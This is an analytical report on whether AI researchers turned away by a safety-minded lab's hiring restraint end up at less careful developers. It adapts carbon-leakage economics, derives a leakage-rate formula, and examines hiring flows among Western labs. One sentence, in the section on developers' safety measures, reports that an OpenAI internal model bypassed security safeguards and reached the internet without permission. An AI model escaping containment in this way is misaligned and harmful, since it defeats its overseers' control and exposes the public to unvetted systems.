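# Displacement of AI Researchers to Less Careful Developers When Safety-Minded Labs Restrain Hiring

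## What hiring restraint and leakage mean

An AI company that wants to slow its own progress for the sake of safety could hire fewer researchers. But most of the people it does not hire will keep working, some of them for less careful companies. For example, a cautious lab might freeze research hiring for a year, and a candidate who had reached its final interviews might then join a rival that tests its models less thoroughly before release. The cautious lab would have one researcher fewer than it would have had without the freeze, and the rival would have one more, so the freeze may not have made anyone safer.

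In this report, hiring restraint means any rule or commitment by which an AI developer hires fewer researchers, pays them less or recruits less from rivals than it otherwise would. The restrained lab is the developer bound by the rule, and an outside developer is any developer the rule does not bind, whether it is more careful or less. Displacement is the research that people do at an outside developer because of the restraint. It includes work by researchers who were already there and would have left for the restrained lab, but stayed because it had no vacancy.

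### Why a lab might hold back, and how

Hiring restraint is meant to give safety work more time to catch up before AI models become dangerous. Researchers design and run the experiments that make the models more capable, so a lab's capabilities should grow more slowly with fewer of them.

Many people in the industry now want more time. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from their failures. People in the field call such a slowdown "pacing the frontier", where the frontier means the most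 capable models in existence. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines the phrase as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. Hiring restraint is one conceivable way to do this.

It is uncertain how much hiring restraint slows a lab, because AI systems now do part of the research themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from the help of AI. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic concealed much of the evidence for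 commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. If the finding is right, a lab could freeze its headcount and still accelerate. Each researcher may also matter more than before, since one person can now direct a good deal of automated work. In that case a freeze would slow the restrained lab more, and a displaced researcher would also add more to a rival with similar tools.

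Hiring restraint can take several forms. A hiring freeze stops a lab from taking on new researchers for a period. A headcount cap limits how many researchers a lab employs but lets it replace those who leave. A pay cap limits what a lab offers candidates, who can still decide whether to accept. A no-poach pact is an agreement between two or more employers not to recruit each other's staff. A cap on certain roles restricts hiring for some kinds of work, such as research that makes models more capable, and leaves other hiring open.

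### Carbon leakage and the leakage rate

Climate economists have long studied a similar problem, called carbon leakage. Cameron and Baudry (2023), in *The case for carbon leakage and border adjustments*, give the usual definition of it as a displacement of emissions from a region with stringent climate policies to one with less stringent policies. Their main example is the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which requires producers to hand in allowances to cover each year's emissions. The allowances raise costs, and if costs rise enough, foreign producers take part of the market or European firms move production abroad. Emissions then fall in Europe but rise elsewhere.

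The leakage rate is the share of a country's emissions cut that is offset by a resulting rise elsewhere. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions abroad rise by 14 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 14% and global emissions fall by 86 tonnes. Bonnet and Cosbey (2024) interpret measured rates the same way in *Addressing Carbon Leakage*. The size of real leakage rates is disputed, and Burton, Windorf and Ye (2026) call the evidence mixed in *Border Carbon Adjustments*.

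For AI labour, the leakage rate is the number of researchers that outside developers gain divided by the number that restrained labs give up. If a hiring freeze leaves a lab with 50 fewer researchers than it would otherwise have had, and outside developers with 20 more, the rate is 40%. The other 30 may be teaching at universities, working in finance or doing something else outside AI development.

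Both numbers in that fraction are comparisons with a world in which the restraint never happened, so asking the 50 people where they went would not be enough. If 30 of them joined outside developers, but ten of those filled posts that would otherwise have gone to people who instead left the field, the outside developers gained only 20 researchers. A count based on people the lab turned away can also understate the gain, because it misses everyone who stayed at a rival because the lab was not hiring.

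### Three channels, and their counterparts in AI labour

Cameron and Baudry distinguish three channels of carbon leakage and set aside a fourth, changes in the terms of trade between countries, as probably negligible. Each of the three has a counterpart in the market for AI researchers, though the match gets looser with each one.

Through the competition channel, regulated firms lose business to unregulated ones. Similarly, a lab with fewer researchers may release its models later and lose customers and investors to competitors, who can then afford to hire more people. Small delays could matter, because the leading companies are close together. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.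 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. These statements by competitors about slowing down in general make it plausible that rivals would benefit from one lab's hiring restraint, but they don't show how many researchers would move.

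The energy channel is less visible. When a regulated region burns less oil and gas, world prices fall, and firms elsewhere burn more. The labour-market equivalent is a fall in the cost of hiring researchers. When a large employer stops bidding for them, other employers can fill their posts more quickly or for less money, and some will open posts they could not have afforded before. This can happen even if an outside developer sells different products from the restrained lab, or none at all, as long as it hires from the same pool. Cameron and Baudry found that climate policymakers consider competition but generally leave out the energy channel. People who picture displacement as one candidate moving to one rival are likely to make the same omission. The strength of the effect among AI researchers has to be inferred, and depends largely on how quickly the supply of qualified people can change.

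The innovation channel works in the opposite direction. Strict environmental rules push firms to invent cleaner processes, and when those inventions spread, emissions can fall even in places without rules. Cameron and Baudry note that leakage through this channel can be negative, meaning that a cut at home leads to a further cut abroad. In AI, the equivalent is the spread of know-how. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt safety techniques that one company has published and match its responsible practices to attract talent. A restrained lab that put more of its effort into safety might help everyone this way. But methods for making models more capable also spread and can add to the risk, so the sign of this channel's effect is less certain in AI than for carbon. The leakage rate defined above also excludes this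 effect, because published safety methods change only how much danger a rival's researchers create, not how many researchers it has.

Hiring restraint could weaken this helpful channel. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If a lab recruits fewer people, fewer such messages are sent. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this and offers no figures, but if he is even partly right, a safety-minded lab that freezes hiring loses some of its influence on rivals as well as the researchers.

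### Where the analogy fails

Unlike carbon emissions, researchers choose where they go, and they choose for reasons other than pay. If many of Anthropic's recruits came for its safety practices, as Amodei reports, then some of the people turned away by a hiring freeze would look for another careful developer, a university or a safety nonprofit before considering a careless developer. This would lower the leakage rate, or at least send the leakage to better places. But these same people might be the ones whose loss would most hurt a cautious lab.

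An experienced researcher who moves to a rival also brings knowledge of what worked and what failed at the old lab. Carbon leakage involves no such transfer, since a tonne of carbon dioxide from a foreign steelworks has the same effect on the climate as a domestic tonne and gives the steelworks no new knowledge. Developers evidently think what their researchers know is worth guarding. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Forms of restraint therefore differ in a way that has no parallel in carbon policy. A hiring freeze turns away people who have not yet learned the lab's methods, while a pay cap that also applies to existing staff may push out people who know them well.

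The most serious difference is that researchers, unlike tonnes of emissions, are not interchangeable. One person may contribute a method that a whole field adopts, and another may add little. The employer also matters. Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends largely on what developers decide, such as how they test their safeguards and whether they hold back a model that looks wrong. On that view, the same researcher doing similar work adds more risk at a careless developer than at a careful one. Carbon leakage has to reach 100% to cancel the climate benefit of restraint, but a much lower rate of researcher leakage could cancel the benefit of hiring restraint if the outside developers are careless enough. A high rate could be harmless if they are more careful than the restrained lab.

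### Whether any developer restrains hiring for safety

No AI developer appears to have adopted or publicly proposed a hiring restraint for safety reasons, although a quiet internal limit could exist with little public trace. Leading developers announced several costly safety measures in the second half of 2026, but the reported ones apply to models, computers and the assignment of existing staff rather than to hiring.

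OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some of its model work in August after finding that a forthcoming model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also adopted a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model for capabilities research. Diario TI lists these and Anthropic's other voluntary measures, which Amodei presents as experiments rather than permanent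 commitments and which do not include a limit on hiring.

One item on the list comes close to hiring restraint. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, most from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that it is now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. For capability research, the effect resembles a cap on certain roles. But the researchers still work for Anthropic, so the transfers do not in themselves send anyone to a rival.

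The public proposals also do not address hiring. Amodei's three-step plan of September called for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. In the passage of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that Fortune (2026) quoted, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The worries about leakage in this debate concern whole companies and countries. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants binding rules because a single company that ignored voluntary ones could endanger the public.

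AI developers also freeze hiring for reasons other than safety. In August 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, stopped hiring in its AI division after bringing in more than 50 researchers and engineers, and barred staff from moving between teams within the division. A spokesperson attributed the freeze to "basic organisational planning" and yearly budgeting, according to Dawn's *Meta freezes AI hiring, calls it ‘basic organisational planning’*.

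Nobody has directly measured how many AI researchers a safety-motivated hiring restraint would displace, because there is no known case of one. Measuring this would require a restraint with a known starting date, a good estimate of whom the lab would otherwise have hired, and a comparison of staffing changes at outside developers with those that would have happened anyway. Until such a case exists, any figure for the leakage rate has to be inferred from how researchers ordinarily move between developers, or borrowed from restrictions in other fields.

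## How a hiring cut at some labs raises hiring at others

Nobody has measured the leakage rate for AI researchers, but a simple supply-and-demand model shows what it depends on. In the model, all frontier researchers belong to one labour market, where pay rises when employers want more people and falls when they want fewer. This is a fair approximation of how the leading companies recruit. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that they hire from the same small pool of researchers.

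Suppose some of these companies cap headcount. They withdraw offers, leave vacancies unfilled and stop approaching people at rival firms. Candidates then have fewer offers to choose between and can't bargain as hard. Rivals spend less on keeping their own staff, because fewer employees have a competing offer to show their manager. Pay across the market falls a little, or rises more slowly than it would have, and posts take less time to fill.

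Outside developers respond to lower pay by hiring more people, much as firms in unregulated regions burn more fuel when its price falls. But lower pay will also lead some researchers to move to finance or a university, or to retire early, and some students to choose a different field. The leakage rate is high if most of the adjustment comes from extra hiring and low if most of it comes from people leaving or never entering the field.

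### Deriving the leakage rate

The calculation needs three quantities:

- The outside share, s, is the fraction of all frontier researchers who work for outside developers. It equals one minus coverage, so coverage of 80% means that s is 0.2.
- The demand elasticity, η (eta), is the percentage by which outside developers expand their research staff when pay falls by 1%.
- The supply elasticity, ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which the total number of people willing to do frontier research shrinks when pay falls by 1%.

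Let N be the total number of researchers before the cap, and suppose the cap makes pay fall by x%. Outside developers start with sN researchers, so they gain η × x% × sN. Meanwhile, ε × x% × N people leave frontier research or never enter it. In net terms, everyone the restrained labs give up must be in one of these two groups. The leakage rate, L, is the outside developers' gain divided by the sum of the two groups. Both x and N cancel, which leaves:

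L = ηs / (ε + ηs)

The top of the fraction is how readily outside developers take on more staff, multiplied by their initial size. The bottom is that product plus how readily people leave the field.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 frontier researchers, half of them at restrained labs, and a cap leaves those labs with 100 fewer. Let η = 1 and ε = 0.5. If pay falls by 1%, outside developers hire 50 more people (1% of their 5,000) and another 50 (0.5% of the 10,000) leave the field. This accounts for all 100, so the leakage rate is 50%.

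In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours considered how many jobs an occupation gains when one more person decides to enter it. In the textbook model, the number is between zero and one, and it is exactly half when supply and demand respond equally to pay. A researcher whom a restrained lab does not hire is in effect one more entrant to the market that outside developers recruit from.

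The formula is accurate only for fairly small changes, because people and employers may respond differently to a large fall in pay. It also applies only to a headcount cap, which fixes the number of researchers at the restrained labs regardless of salaries. Under a pay cap, that number would depend on what rivals offered.

### Coverage and the fixed pool

Wider coverage lowers the leakage rate because fewer outside developers remain to hire researchers. With the same elasticities, L falls from 50% to 29% when s is 0.2, and to 9% when s is 0.05. If one lab employing a tenth of all frontier researchers restrained hiring alone, the rate would be 64%.

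Forestry has a similar effect. *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs* (Murray, McCarl and Lee, 2004) examines what happens when a government pays landowners not to log. Timber becomes scarcer, its price rises, and the owners of unprotected forests log more. The paper's leakage formula has the same structure as the one above, with supply and demand swapped. The supply of timber from unprotected forests replaces outside developers' demand for researchers, and the demand for timber replaces the supply of researchers. In the paper's example, both elasticities are 1 and the protected forests had supplied a tenth as much timber as the others, which gives a leakage rate of 47%.

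Murray and colleagues use this formula to argue against ignoring leakage from small projects. A small project causes less total leakage but loses a larger share of its benefit to it. Likewise, a hiring freeze at one lab would send few researchers to other labs, but they would be a large share of the researchers the lab would otherwise have hired.

If the pool of researchers is fixed, ε is zero, the formula reduces to ηs/ηs, and L is 100% whatever the coverage. Nobody leaves the field, so pay has to fall until outside developers have hired everyone the restrained labs gave up. In the example with 10,000 researchers, pay would have to fall by 2% at 50% coverage. At 95% coverage, outside developers have only 500 researchers and would have to hire another 100, so pay would have to fall by roughly 20%. A fall that large would presumably persuade some researchers to leave the field. A fixed pool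 is therefore a reasonable approximation for a small restraint over a few months, but it becomes less believable as coverage grows.

### How elastic the supply of researchers is

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of either elasticity for AI researchers. The closest evidence comes from other scientists and engineers, and most of it suggests that supply is inelastic in the short run, meaning that the number of workers changes little when pay changes.

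The most detailed estimates come from Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*. They used American patent applications from 1970 to 2019 to track how more than seven million inventors divided their effort among research fields. They used the market value of each field's patents, based on how share prices moved when the patent office announced them, as a proxy for what inventors could expect to earn there. When that value rose by 1%, research effort in the field rose by only 0.14%. The response was 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% from 1996. They suggest that growing specialisation may explain the decline.

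The true elasticity for AI researchers could be higher. A 1% rise in the value of patents may raise an inventor's pay by less than 1%, in which case people respond to pay more strongly than these figures suggest. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used wages and employment in research occupations, including computing, instead of patents, they estimated an elasticity of 2.57, though this was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The elasticity also varies widely by field. They estimated 2.27 for electronic circuitry and 0.016 for static stores, a category of computer memory. If η = 1 and half of all researchers work at outside developers, the leakage rate would be 18% with the first value and 97% with the second.

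Other considerations suggest a lower elasticity. The estimates describe people moving between fields, whereas a hiring restraint has to push people out of a field that pays exceptionally well. Someone who earns several times a professor's salary is unlikely to leave because of a 1% drop. Axios also reports that some researchers expect AI systems to eventually take over more of their work, and expect such high pay for their expertise to last only a limited time. They therefore have a reason to keep working now even if salaries fall slightly.

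Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data on the wages of American scientific staff and concluded that the supply of these workers was quite inelastic. When the government funds more research, much of the money therefore goes into higher wages. Firms that receive no public money must pay those wages too, so they do less inventive work. By the same reasoning, a large employer that hires fewer researchers should leave more for others to hire.

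Supply responds more over several years, because most of the response has to come from people who have not finished their training. As Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out, a biologist can't become a computer scientist within a year, but a biology undergraduate can switch when choosing a graduate programme. They estimated supply elasticities between 0.12 and 0.3 over ten years, compared with 0.05 to 0.18 in the short run.

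Students have sometimes responded much more strongly than that. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, a study of US petroleum engineering, reports that universities quadrupled the number of graduates in the field between 2003 and 2013, after hiring and starting salaries jumped. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that engineering enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. Kuehn and Salzman write that engineers' long and highly prescribed training makes supply lag behind demand, so wages can rise considerably before new graduates arrive. Training in AI research is less prescribed, but it also takes years.

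A one-year hiring freeze would end before most of this adjustment had begun. It might not deter many students anyway, since Ryoo and Rosen found that a model in which students try to forecast future demand fits the data on engineers. Students who expect a freeze to be temporary have little reason to choose another career because of it. A permanent cap would give students more reason to look elsewhere.

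The table shows the leakage rates the formula gives for different supply elasticities when η is 1. These rates are calculated from evidence about inventors, not measured at AI labs.

| Supply elasticity (ε) | 50% coverage | 80% coverage | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed pool) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.07 (inventors, 1996–2019) | 88% | 74% | 42% |
| 0.14 (inventors, 1970–2019) | 78% | 59% | 26% |
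| 0.3 (top of the ten-year estimates) | 63% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.5 (the value in the worked example) | 50% | 29% | 9% |

Based on the inventor estimates, a hiring restraint covering half the field would lose well over half its effect on researcher numbers to increased hiring elsewhere. Even with 95% coverage, this leakage would be substantial in the short run.

### How much outside developers' demand responds to pay

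There is even less evidence about demand. O'Connell (1972), in *The Labor Market for Engineers*, found that relative wages did not significantly affect how many engineers firms employed, whereas spending on research and development mostly did. If AI developers behave the same way, η could be well below 1. With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.14, for instance, the leakage rate at 50% coverage would be 42%, down from 78% in the table. But O'Connell's evidence is more than fifty years old, and Ryoo and Rosen found that demand for engineers did respond to the price of their services.

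Computing power is one plausible limit on AI developers' demand for researchers. A company with a fixed number of chips may gain little from hiring more researchers, even at lower salaries, because they would have to share the chips with existing staff. A company that has just built a large data centre might want many more people at current salaries.

The leakage rate L depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities, so it stays the same if η and ε both double. This weakens the case for expecting less leakage from a long restraint. Over several years, students can choose other fields, but outside developers also have time to raise money, buy chips and set up new teams. Leakage would decline only if the elasticity of supply rose by a larger proportion than the elasticity of demand.

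### Displacement without a move

The outside developers' gain includes researchers who would have left for a restrained lab but stay because it has no vacancy. If their employer would never have found a suitable replacement for one of them, it gains a whole researcher. If it would have hired an equally good replacement within a week, its headcount is the same either way, and the person it would have hired may join another outside developer or leave the field. The formula includes all of these cases because it compares total staffing with and without the restraint. Where the supply of researchers is inelastic, replacements are hard to find, so more of the researchers who stay are a real gain for their employers.

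This kind of displacement is probably common among experienced staff, since the labs recruit heavily from one another. Axios mentions John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who left Google for Anthropic. If Anthropic had been unable to hire him, he might have stayed at Google.

A rival can gain more than its headcount shows when its researchers stay. It keeps people who already know its systems, when it might otherwise have had newcomers who needed months to learn them. Axios reports that frequent departures also interrupt projects and unsettle the people left behind, so a rival that loses fewer researchers may get more work out of the rest. But a researcher who stays brings the rival no knowledge from the restrained lab.

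### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula is exact only if all researchers have the same skills, pay adjusts freely, researchers choose employers only by pay, and no new developers appear. None of these conditions quite holds for AI labs.

Differences in skill can push the leakage rate either way. The rate will be lower than the formula suggests if outside developers don't need the people whom restrained labs give up. Murray and colleagues found that leakage from forest protection depends critically on whether buyers can replace timber from the protected forests with other timber. Similarly, a specialist in safety testing may find few openings at a developer that does little of it. But the rate is probably higher among the most sought-after researchers. 80,000 Hours observed that some employers struggle to find anyone who meets their very specific criteria, so each suitable person who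 accepts a job there increases the total staff by nearly one. If outside developers hire exceptional researchers this way, they will create a post for nearly every one who becomes available. Leakage could then be moderate when measured by headcount but close to 100% among the people who contribute most to progress.

Rigid pay can also either lower or raise the leakage rate. If outside developers have fixed headcounts and don't lower salaries, extra candidates don't get jobs, and the rate falls towards zero. 80,000 Hours gives the example of medical training in the United Kingdom, where the number of places is nearly fixed however many people apply. But if outside developers already have vacancies they can't fill, researchers can fill them immediately, before pay changes, and the rate will be higher than the formula predicts. The fierce competition for staff suggests that the leading AI companies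 are closer to having unfilled vacancies than queues of qualified applicants, though this is inferred from news reports rather than a count of vacancies.

A preference for a particular lab's mission lowers the leakage rate. Researchers told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach, and ideological differences between companies matter to some of them. If 30 of every 100 people the restrained labs give up would leave frontier research rather than join a rival at any salary, outside developers could hire only from the other 70, and a leakage rate of 50% would fall to 35%. This effect may be weakening. A source told Axios that Amodei is concerned about new recruits coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

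The leakage rate is higher when researchers strongly prefer to stay in the field. 80,000 Hours argues that people who strongly want to work for charities tend to stay in that sector when pay falls, which makes the supply of labour inelastic. Researchers who believe that AI will transform the world and want to help build it are likely to behave the same way, working for their second-choice developer rather than leaving the field.

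Leakage is also higher when new employers can enter the market. In a model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, an established firm that hires more researchers drives up their pay, so startups with only slightly profitable ideas can no longer afford to enter. The economists call this defensive hiring. In American data, higher research spending by established firms predicted fewer new firms in the same industry over the next five years, and the relationship was stronger where the supply of researchers was less elastic. This correlation with spending doesn't show what a hiring limit would do, but it suggests that restraint at large labs would make room for startups. Each startup would add to outside demand, but the formula includes only demand from existing developers.

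Existing companies can also create new places to work. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, found that American multinationals that could not get enough visas for skilled foreign workers hired more people at their existing foreign affiliates and opened affiliates in new countries. If a hiring restraint covered a lab in only one country, the lab might expand in another.

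Finally, the formula omits the competition channel, through which outside developers win customers and investors from restrained labs and spend the money on hiring. Suppose this leads them to add 10 posts for every 100 researchers the restrained labs give up, before any change in pay. The other 90 researchers then divide between outside developers and the rest of the economy according to the formula. If the formula gives a leakage rate of 50%, the total rises to 55%. If it gives 9%, the total doubles to about 18%. The competition channel therefore makes the most difference when leakage through pay is low.

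*Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) found a similar pattern for emissions. Leakage through the fuel market falls as fuel supply becomes more elastic and rises as fuel demand becomes more elastic, while leakage through competition between firms does the opposite. In the paper's simulations of European climate policy, the fuel market caused more leakage than competition did unless fuel supply was quite elastic and demand quite inelastic. By analogy, when a lab restrains hiring, changes in pay should move more AI researchers to other developers than lost business does in the short run, when few can enter or leave the field. But if O'Connell's finding about engineers applies to AI, and research budgets influence hiring more than salaries do, then an outside developer that attracts the restrained lab's investors could gain more researchers than one that can only hire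 them for less.

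## Moves between Western AI labs and into startups

The leakage formula estimates the number of researchers gained by outside developers, but not which developers gain them. Leaving aside moves to China, the best evidence on destinations comes from ordinary job changes among the leading Western labs. These show where researchers go while every lab is still hiring.

### Where researchers leaving Google DeepMind go

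*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the most detailed recent figures, which come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers. In August 2026, Zeki compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of the people who had left Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% could have gone to a different technology company, a startup, a university or no job at all.

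Zeki also compared how many people each lab hired with how many left, and estimated how fast research and engineering staff had grown.

| Lab | Hires per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported |
| Google DeepMind | about 12 (second quarter of 2023), about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

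If Anthropic had capped its headcount in 2025 and only replaced people who left, it would have made one hire for every 22 it actually made, a cut of about 95%. At DeepMind's latest ratio of hires to departures, the same cap would cut hiring by about half. If Anthropic kept growing by 152% a year, a one-year freeze would leave it with about three fewer researchers for every two it employed at the start. Many of those recruits would come from outside the frontier labs, but a large number of people would still be looking for another employer.

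Outsiders can't check Zeki Data's (2025) claim that its dataset is the most accurate of its kind, because the dataset is proprietary. The analysis relies on public information, so it may undercount staff. It also excludes managers and executives, so it may miss some of the senior people who leave to found companies. The ratios cover different periods, and Nolan's article gives percentages of the people who left DeepMind but not the total number.

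Some people who left may not have started their next job yet. Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that DeepMind was reportedly using noncompete clauses to keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months after they left, while continuing to pay them. People on this "garden leave" might appear in public profiles as having no new employer. If so, the 40% includes some future employees of rival labs.

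### Diversion shares if Anthropic stopped hiring

A diversion share is the fraction of the people a restrained lab does not hire who end up at a given destination. The simplest way to estimate diversion shares from Zeki's data is to assume that if Anthropic had hired nobody from DeepMind, the people it hired would have spread across the other destinations in proportion to their popularity. Those destinations took 75 of every 100 people who left DeepMind. Meta took 21 of the 75, so it would receive 28% of the people Anthropic did not hire. OpenAI took 14 and would receive 19%, and all other destinations together would receive 53%.

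This calculation ignores people who would stay at DeepMind. Zeki's percentages describe only researchers who left, and some of them probably left because Anthropic made them an offer. DeepMind is also an outside developer, so if they had stayed, their work there would count as displacement. The table shows where every 100 people Anthropic does not hire would go if some stayed and the rest spread out in proportion. The shares who stay are assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

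| Would stay at DeepMind | Would go to Meta | Would go to OpenAI | Would go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 19 | 53 |
| 25 | 21 | 14 | 40 |
| 50 | 14 | 9 | 27 |
| 75 | 7 | 5 | 13 |

The three large rivals employ 47 of the 100 if nobody stays and 73 if half stay. Leaving out those who stay therefore understates leakage to other frontier labs and overstates Meta's and OpenAI's shares.

Anthropic has recruited heavily from rival labs, so if it restrained hiring, many of the engineers it would have hired would likely stay at those labs. Nolan's 2025 article cites a report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1.

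The assumption of proportional spreading is also doubtful, because Anthropic's recruits may differ from other people who leave DeepMind and may live where the choice of employers is different. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, and Zeki found that Anthropic and Mistral AI, a French developer, gained most from the fall. A researcher in Paris who could not join Anthropic might consider Mistral before a job in California.

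Even accurate diversion shares would not give the leakage rate, because some of these people would take jobs that outside developers would have filled anyway. The shares also apply only to people who start at DeepMind. Someone finishing a doctorate or working at a bank has different options, including never entering frontier research.

### Why researchers move

Researchers' reasons for moving suggest what they might do if their preferred lab had no vacancy. Money is a common reason. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the recent departures reflected cash-heavy offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, low morale, and frustration about Google's position in the AI race. For someone who wants shares in a leading AI company before it goes public, OpenAI is a closer substitute for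 Anthropic than Meta is. A hiring freeze at Anthropic might therefore send more than 19% of such people to OpenAI.

Some researchers move to get more computing power. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher who had left to start a company. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, according to Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Only a few companies can offer the computing power a researcher like Shazeer wants, so if one of them stopped hiring, such a researcher would probably choose another rather than a university or small startup.

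Freedom to choose research topics matters too, especially to people who joined DeepMind when it did more open-ended science. A former engineer told Nolan that people who arrived before 2023 believed they were joining a research lab and were "suddenly" asked to build products for Google. Researchers with this complaint might prefer a university or their own company to any large developer.

Others leave because they object to what their employer does. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* describes several people who resigned in 2026 over agreements that let the US military use Google's models in classified settings. One of them, Alex Turner, had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years. People like these seem unlikely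 to join a less careful developer just because Anthropic has no vacancy.

These accounts don't show how common each motive is. They come mostly from prominent researchers and anonymous employees, and a person who moves for several reasons may mention only the most respectable one. Motives can also change. In July 2025, according to Mint's *Battle for AI talent heats up*, members of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, turned down offers from Meta worth between $200 million and $1 billion. Several of the startup's researchers left within a year, and a source attributed most of the departures to money.

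### Whether internal restrictions drive researchers out

Some forms of restraint would limit recruitment and also change existing staff's work. For example, a cap on capability roles might require a lab to move people to other projects. DeepMind's tightening of its publication rules is a rough test of whether researchers leave when their employer restricts them, although the company did it for commercial reasons.

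The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. It found that researchers had more trouble publishing, particularly when a study might expose weaknesses in a product or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the lab's hiring and retention worsened around the time it tightened the rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested the change may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

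The timing is weak evidence because Zeki's comparison begins in 2023, about two years before the Financial Times report, and the published ratios don't show whether the decline sped up after the new rules. The ratio of hires to departures can also fall without more people leaving. If a lab loses 5% of its researchers each year and hires 60 for every 100 it employs, its ratio is 12 to 1. If it later hires only 10 per 100, the ratio falls to 2 to 1, although researchers are leaving at the same rate.

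A comparison between research fields would be more informative, because the embargo applied to generative AI. Zeki found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year specialised in language models and multimodal systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind became stronger in robotics and in machine learning for science. The embargo could have caused this pattern by driving people out, but so could higher pay elsewhere, because language-model specialists are the people rival labs most want.

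The leavers' destinations also count against publication as the main motive. A researcher who cared most about publishing would have little reason to join a company that guards its methods, yet a quarter of DeepMind's leavers went to Anthropic, which plans to protect its algorithmic secrets more closely. The publication rules may have mattered indirectly, by removing a reason to accept lower pay at DeepMind. They may have contributed to the departures, but the morale problems, rival offers and pre-IPO shares that DeepMind staff described could be enough to explain why people left.

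Other restrictions are more clearly linked to particular departures. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* reports, citing another publication, that OpenAI moved staff and computing power from experimental research to its chatbot. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, repeatedly asked for more computing power for his work on models that keep learning after training. OpenAI refused, and he left in January 2026. At DeepMind, managers reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left DeepMind, though some may have left before the reassignments.

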